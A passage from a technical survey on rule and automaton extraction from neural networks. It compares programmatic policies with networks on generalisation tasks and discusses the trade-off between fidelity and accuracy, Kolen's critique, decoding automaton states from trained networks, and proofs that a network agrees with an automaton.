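| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
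| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network did at least as well as the programs on every task at both sizes, and much better on TopOff and FourCorner. In the original comparison, the programs had done better on the large grids for almost every task.

This result supports the idea that a correct assumption helps, but shows that the assumption needn't be part of an explicit rule. The new network's input consists of a few yes-or-no facts about nearby cells and one of five actions. This gives finitely many possible inputs, and the same ones occur on small and large grids, so a larger grid is hardly out of distribution for this network. In a maze, it can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works at any size, while a network that receives the whole grid gets an entirely new input when the grid is larger.

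The LSTM had the same view of nearby cells and still generalised badly, so the form of the memory probably mattered too. An LSTM's state can take values on a long walk that it never took on a short one, whereas the last action is always one of five possibilities. Rajabpour and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that LSTMs are harder to train. The poor results on some small grids support it, though both explanations could be true.

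The restriction to nearby cells removes distractions, but it can also remove information that the task needs. On the small Harvester grid, the network that received the whole grid scored 0.90 and the simple network only 0.59.

### Where a gap remained

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) includes a parking task, the hardest of the existing benchmarks, in which a car has to leave a space between two parked cars by moving forwards and backwards repeatedly. The policy is a small state machine. Each state specifies an action, such as "forward and left", and the policy changes state when a measurement passes a threshold, for example when the car in front is too close. This form suits a task that repeats the same few movements.

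The distance between the parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 in training and only 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks and tested each on 100 starting positions per setting.

| Measure | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training positions solved on average | 26% | 86% |
| Test positions solved on average | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all training positions | 6% | 40% |
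| Policies that solved all test positions | 6% | 0% |

The networks averaged slightly higher than the state machines on the test, but their performance dropped much more from training to test. Six networks solved every training position, but none of them solved every test position. The two state machines that solved every training position also solved every test position. The state machines therefore look better if a user can identify policies that work perfectly in training, but this conclusion is based on eight policies. A policy chosen at random from either kind would do badly.

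Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better benchmarks should require something that is hard for networks to learn, especially a stack or a queue. A stack returns the most recently stored item first and a queue the oldest, and both can grow as needed. Like $a^n b^n$, a task that requires one cannot be solved with a fixed, finite memory, so the right rule form would be a program with a stack or queue.

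One example is finding a path through a large grid with few walls, where the agent can observe only nearby cells. Following a wall no longer works, because there is often no wall to follow. Networks with a GRU, trained on 20×20 maps, averaged 0.09 on maps of that size and 0.11 on 100×100 maps. Working from the same 20×20 maps, FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves programs, produced breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This program, which keeps a queue of cells to visit next, scored 1.00 on both sizes.

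The task is a good candidate for a real gap, but the experiment doesn't yet establish one. The networks already failed on the small maps, so the experiment couldn't test whether successful behaviour generalises. The program result comes from a single run, and a language model's training code very likely included breadth-first search. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm also assumes the agent can jump between distant cells. A fairer test would give both policies the same possible moves, start with small maps that the networks can learn to solve, and then use larger ones.

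## What a rule that beats its network says about the network

An automaton that is more accurate than its network can't be a fully faithful copy of it. Their error rates limit how often the two disagree.

### Where the automaton and the network disagree

Suppose the network is wrong on a share $e_N$ of the test strings, the automaton on a share $e_A$, and both on a share $b$. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong:

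$$\text{disagreement} = (e_N - b) + (e_A - b) = e_N + e_A - 2b$$

The share $b$ lies between 0 and the smaller of the two error rates. Omlin and Giles's networks trained on 1,000 strings had an average error of 4.59% on strings of length 1,000, and the smallest consistent automata averaged 0.02%. If both averages cover the same networks, the automata disagreed with their networks on an average of between 4.57% and 4.61% of the strings.

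The automata had a fidelity of about 95.4%, but the disagreements were concentrated where fidelity matters most, on the strings that the networks misclassified. The automata repeated at most 0.02 of the 4.59 percentage points of network error, or 0.4% of the errors. They therefore misdescribed the networks on at least 99.6% of those strings.

With 300 training strings, the networks' error was 25.89% and the automata's was 12.39%, so by the same formula they could have disagreed on anywhere from 13.50% to 38.28% of strings. The disagreement would be lowest if the automata erred only on strings their networks also got wrong, and highest if they erred only on strings their networks got right. The published error rates aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

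Fidelity also depends on the length of the test strings. The forgetful unit from the section on drift accepts strings of up to three 0s and rejects longer ones. The one-state automaton that accepts everything therefore has a fidelity of 100% on strings of up to three 0s, but only 40% on strings of up to nine. This automaton describes the language correctly but not the unit, whose behaviour matches the five-state automaton extracted with $q = 10$.

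### Describing the network or replacing it

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argues that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever a network makes a mistake, because a rule that repeats the mistake loses accuracy and one that corrects it loses fidelity. The conflict appeared in an earlier extraction method that Zhou had helped develop, where one configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another did the reverse.

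Researchers at the time commonly judged extracted rules by accuracy, fidelity, consistency between training sessions and ease of reading. Zhou thinks this mixes up two goals. People who extract rules *using* a network want an accurate and readable model of the data and should ignore fidelity, while those who extract rules *for* a network want to understand how it works and should ignore accuracy. Zhou considers rules that are more accurate than the network undesirable for the second goal, because they can't show how the network actually works.

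Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees and calls such a rule "an actively bad result" for anyone trying to understand the network, since it may hide the network's limitations. Jacobsson compares a faulty network to a sick patient. An extraction method that aims for accuracy is much like an instrument that shows a doctor how the patient would be in full health, which would be little help. He designed his extraction method, CrySSMEx, to reproduce the network's mistakes.

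Jacobsson would like a method that lets the user choose how much weight to give to fidelity, accuracy, readability and computing time, whereas Bewley sees no coherent compromise between fidelity and accuracy. On any single string that the network gets wrong, a rule cannot both match the network and be correct. Across many strings, however, a rule can follow the network on some and depart from it on others, as in Wu's proposal to give less weight to the network's answers on long strings. But fidelity on short strings is then only a means of getting an accurate rule, so this is still extraction using a network in Zhou's sense.

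Bewley also extends the argument to agents, such as driving programs, whose actions affect what they encounter next. In one of his examples, researchers trained decision trees to imitate driving policies. The largest trees were more than 99.9% accurate on unseen data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Even a small difference in actions can lead a tree into situations that the original policy never met. Fidelity therefore depends on whether one measures it in the situations the policy encounters or those the tree encounters.

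Still, Zhou's claim that a more accurate rule can't show how the network works is a little too strong. If the automaton is known to be correct, every disagreement between the two is an error by the network. Comparing the network's states with the automaton's may also show where the network goes wrong. Reading the automaton alone would not provide any of this information.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raises the more basic problem that an extracted automaton might reflect how an observer divided up the state space more than it reflects anything about the network.

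In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Extraction usually groups vectors that are close together, but closeness doesn't guarantee the same future outputs. Kolen ran a network with three state units from 1,000 starting vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, they were on both sides of the output threshold. By the fiftieth, they had spread across the whole region in which the network moves. In a network like this, vectors from the same cell eventually separate even when they receive the same inputs, however fine the grid is.

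Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at it at regular intervals and writes r if it is in the right half of the circle and l if it is in the left half. Suppose the dot turns 50 degrees between looks. Each half covers 180 degrees, so the dot stays in each half for three or four looks, and the observer writes sequences such as rrrrlll. Kolen calls a run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence. The two runs differ in length by at most one.

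He then collects the sentences from dots of many different speeds. The resulting language contains $r^n l^n$, $r^n l^{n+1}$ and $r^{n+1} l^n$ for every $n \geq 1$. Like $a^n b^n$, it requires a counter or a stack, which makes it context-free. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same dots produce sentences with three runs of nearly equal length. A single stack can't check this, so the language is context-sensitive, which is a more complex class.

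This example is weaker than it appears. According to Kolen, a dot with a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences when the observer uses two regions, and at most seven with three. A finite automaton can recognise any finite set of sentences, so for a single dot both ways of observing give a regular language. The more complex languages appear only when Kolen combines dots of unlimited variety. The observer also chooses which letters to write down, whereas in networks that recognise languages, training fixes the accept threshold. The set of strings that such a network accepts therefore doesn't depend on how anyone divides its state space.

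But the extracted automaton does depend on it, as the two automata extracted from the forgetful unit show. Kolen's warning therefore applies even to a network that isn't chaotic.

### Replies to Kolen

In 1991, Giles and colleagues found the same ten-state automaton in two networks, and at three values of $q$ in one of them. This was almost certainly not a coincidence. If the automaton were only a product of the grid, changing the grid should have changed it.

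The two networks could still agree because they share training data. The agreement across three grids in one network is better evidence about that network. But other values of $q$ gave different and mostly huge automata, and a network's true structure ought to still appear with a finer grid.

Jacobsson describes a possible test based on this idea. If the number of extracted states keeps growing as the grid gets finer, the network may not be implementing a finite automaton. This test casts doubt on whether the 1991 network that yielded the small automaton only at $q = 2$ implements one. The finer grids may have captured some of the network's mistakes, which the coarse grid had hidden. The test can't be conclusive, because the count would also keep growing for a large finite automaton until the grid had enough cells.

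Jacobsson also cites Casey's proof that extraction can work if the network robustly implements a finite automaton. This shows that Kolen's problem doesn't affect every network. But to rely on the proof, one must already know that the network implements an automaton in this way.

Wang and colleagues responded to Kolen with their finding that random starting states make little difference to extraction. But they trained a new network for each starting state, so each network could adapt to the one it was given. Kolen was concerned with what happens to neighbouring vectors within one trained network. One could test this by slightly shifting a single network's states while it reads a string and checking whether they return to the right region.

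Kolen concedes that the network's dynamics may not matter if one only wants a finite automaton and discards the network afterwards. This makes an exception for what Zhou later called rule extraction using neural networks. Kolen objects to claims about what the network is doing.

### Did the network learn the automaton?

A match between the automaton and the network's correct answers does not show that the automaton is the rule the network has learned, since any correct rule would match those answers. The network may have learned that rule and make mistakes only because it carries it out imprecisely, but showing this requires further evidence.

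The saturated network, in which every unit is fully on or off, can provide some support for the claim that the original network contains the rule. Doubling the forgetful unit's gain and offset, to 6 and −0.4, makes its state settle near 0.82, so that it accepts strings of every length. In the saturated limit, it is exactly the correct one-state automaton. In this sense the unit contains the right rule, but its weights are too small to carry it out. However, this describes how the unit would behave with larger weights rather than how it behaves now.

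The hand-picked network for the 000 language is the opposite case. Its saturated version accepts every string, but the network itself follows the correct automaton exactly. One can prove this by finding a box in the state space for each automaton state, such that each symbol always leads from any point in a box to the box for the correct next state.

| Automaton state | Range of $u$ | Range of $v$ | Box after 0 | Box after 1 | Answer |
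|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97–1 | 0–0.03 | B | A | accept |
| B | 0.97–1 | 0.37–0.43 | C | A | accept |
| C | 0.82–0.91 | 0.84–0.90 | D | A | accept |
| D | 0–0.06 | 0.98–1 | D | D | reject |

For example, reading a 0 in box B gives a new $u$ of $g(6u - 10v)$. Its minimum is 0.821, at $u = 0.97$ and $v = 0.43$, and its maximum is 0.909, at $u = 1$ and $v = 0.37$. Both values lie within box C's range for $u$. The other entries follow in the same way. The start vector (0.60, 0.00) lies outside all the boxes, but it is an accepting vector, and a 0 takes it into B and a 1 into A. The network therefore gives the same answer as the automaton on strings of every length.

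Here the automaton describes the network's own states and transitions, which is the strongest support this interpretation could have. But an automaton that matches the network in this way can't beat it, so if the automaton does better, its states must fail to match the network's somewhere.

### Reading automaton states from a trained network

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, measured how closely trained networks match automata. They generated about 500 random regular languages, whose smallest automata had up to 14 states, and trained a network on each language. They then ran each network and its language's automaton on the same strings, and trained a separate classifier, called a decoder, to predict the automaton's state from the network's state vector.

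The decoders were not very accurate, especially on larger automata. More flexible decoders were no better than linear ones, which use only weighted sums of the vector's values. Michalenko and colleagues then merged automaton states two at a time, each time choosing the merger that made decoding most accurate. After a few mergers, a linear decoder could usually predict the merged state with high accuracy.

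The mergers often made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the first two states to merge were both ones where the automaton reads a run of the letters a to d, but at different places in the address. The network apparently used similar vectors for the same pattern wherever it occurred. In a language of dates, the states that merged mostly represented the same position in the string.

This complicates the idea that the network has learned the smallest automaton. For any two states of that automaton, some continuation of the string is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network that treated the two states as one would therefore misclassify some strings, so if it classified those strings correctly, its vectors must have differed in some way that the decoders missed. The results support a loose resemblance between the network's states and the automaton's, but not an exact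 match.

Even if the automaton's state can be decoded accurately from the network's state, that accuracy may not be the result of training. Any recurrent network's state, trained or not, contains information about the last few symbols, and those symbols often reveal a lot about the automaton's state. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would show how much of the accuracy comes from learning.

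Michalenko and colleagues also defined a measure that could separate imprecise execution from a wrong rule. Their *transitional accuracy* is the share of steps at which the decoded next state is the one the automaton would reach from the decoded current state. Suppose a network for grammar 5 reads 200 symbols, makes one wrong transition at the 51st, and makes only correct transitions after that. In this grammar, the same symbol never takes two different states to the same next state, so the network stays in a wrong state until the end. Its decoded state is right after only 50 of the 200 symbols, or 25%, but its transitional accuracy is 99.5%.

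A network with this pattern on long strings would clearly be following the right rule with occasional errors. A network that had learned a wrong rule would make the same wrong transition whenever it read a certain symbol in a certain state. The measure must be combined with a check of the network's answers, because a decoder that assigns every vector to a single merged state would always score 100%. Michalenko and colleagues used fairly short strings (at most 20 characters for the email language), so they didn't apply the measure to the long strings on which extracted automata beat their networks.

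Merrill and Tsilivis extracted faithful automata for all seven Tomita grammars, but their results can't settle the question either, because their networks had already learned the languages perfectly and left no errors to explain.

In some cases the interpretation is only a metaphor. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM for the digits 1 to 5 wrongly accepted aca11, which has only five symbols and so gives few steps in which small errors could build up. L\* proposed the correct automaton during extraction, but that is poor evidence that this network had learned it.

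### Proving that the two agree

The boxes for the 000 network prove that it agrees with its automaton on every string. For at least some kinds of network, no general method can decide whether any given network and automaton agree on every string. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves this for recurrent language models that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with 0, and store numbers with unlimited precision. These models assign a number to each string instead of accepting or rejecting it.

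With unlimited precision, a single unit can store a whole stack of symbols as the digits of a fraction, so these networks can imitate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera use a network that runs a program and has one unit that switches from 0 to 1 if the program halts. While that unit is at 0, the network gives a probability of one half to ending the string and one half to adding another "a". A one-state probabilistic automaton always does the same, so the two are equivalent only if the program never halts. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so none can decide equivalence for every such network.

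The problem becomes easier if both models assign strings probabilities that add up to 1. One can then decide whether any string's probability differs between them by more than a chosen amount $c$ by checking strings until those checked have a total probability of at least $1-c$ under each model. Each remaining string has a probability of at most $c$ under both models, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than $c$.

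This procedure always ends, but it may take far too long. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that the same question is NP-hard when limited to strings up to a given length, even for a network whose weights and state values need only two bits each. In their proof, each string of $n$ bits sets $n$ logical variables to true or false. The network gives all these strings the same probability, while the automaton gives a higher probability to strings that satisfy more of a formula's conditions. Finding the largest difference would therefore solve the well-known hard problem of deciding whether any string satisfies them all.

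These results don't directly cover the early experiments' sigmoid networks, which only accept or reject. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave the sigmoid case open for their language models. A network on a real computer has finitely many states, so a complete comparison with an automaton is possible in principle, but even eight 32-bit units allow $2^{256}$ combinations, which is too many to check. A proof for a particular network therefore usually has to use its structure, as the method with boxes does, or as Omlin and Giles did when they programmed automata into networks with large enough weights.

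Testing on a random sample takes less computation but gives a weaker result. If the network and automaton agree on all of $m$ random strings, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about $3/m$ of strings from the same distribution. For 100,000 strings, the limit is 0.003%. The test can still miss an important error that affects only strings that are rare in random samples, such as long strings with a single run of three 0s.

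### Checking the rule and using it

An automaton is much easier to check than a network. To find out whether a four-state automaton ever accepts a string containing 000, one can run it alongside the four-state automaton that detects 000. There are at most 16 pairs of states, and following the transitions shows which pairs can occur. If no reachable pair combines an accepting state with the state that records 000, the automaton rejects every string containing 000, whatever its length.

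This guarantee doesn't extend to the network, which can break the requirement on strings where it disagrees with the automaton. Such strings must exist if the automaton is more accurate. The check still gives a limited assurance, because the network can break the requirement only on those strings. With the error rates of Omlin and Giles's networks trained on 1,000 strings, this would allow violations on up to 4.61% of random strings of length 1,000. Someone choosing inputs deliberately could take them all from that 4.61%.

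One solution is to use the automaton in place of the network, so that the checks apply to the system that is running. Bewley notes that in high-stakes decisions, removing the black box completely may be what people want. The automaton then needs its own evidence, such as results on labelled strings that were not used to choose it. On tasks that require counting, the network may be better than the automaton. Anyone who keeps using the network has to test it directly, on strings as long as those it will classify.
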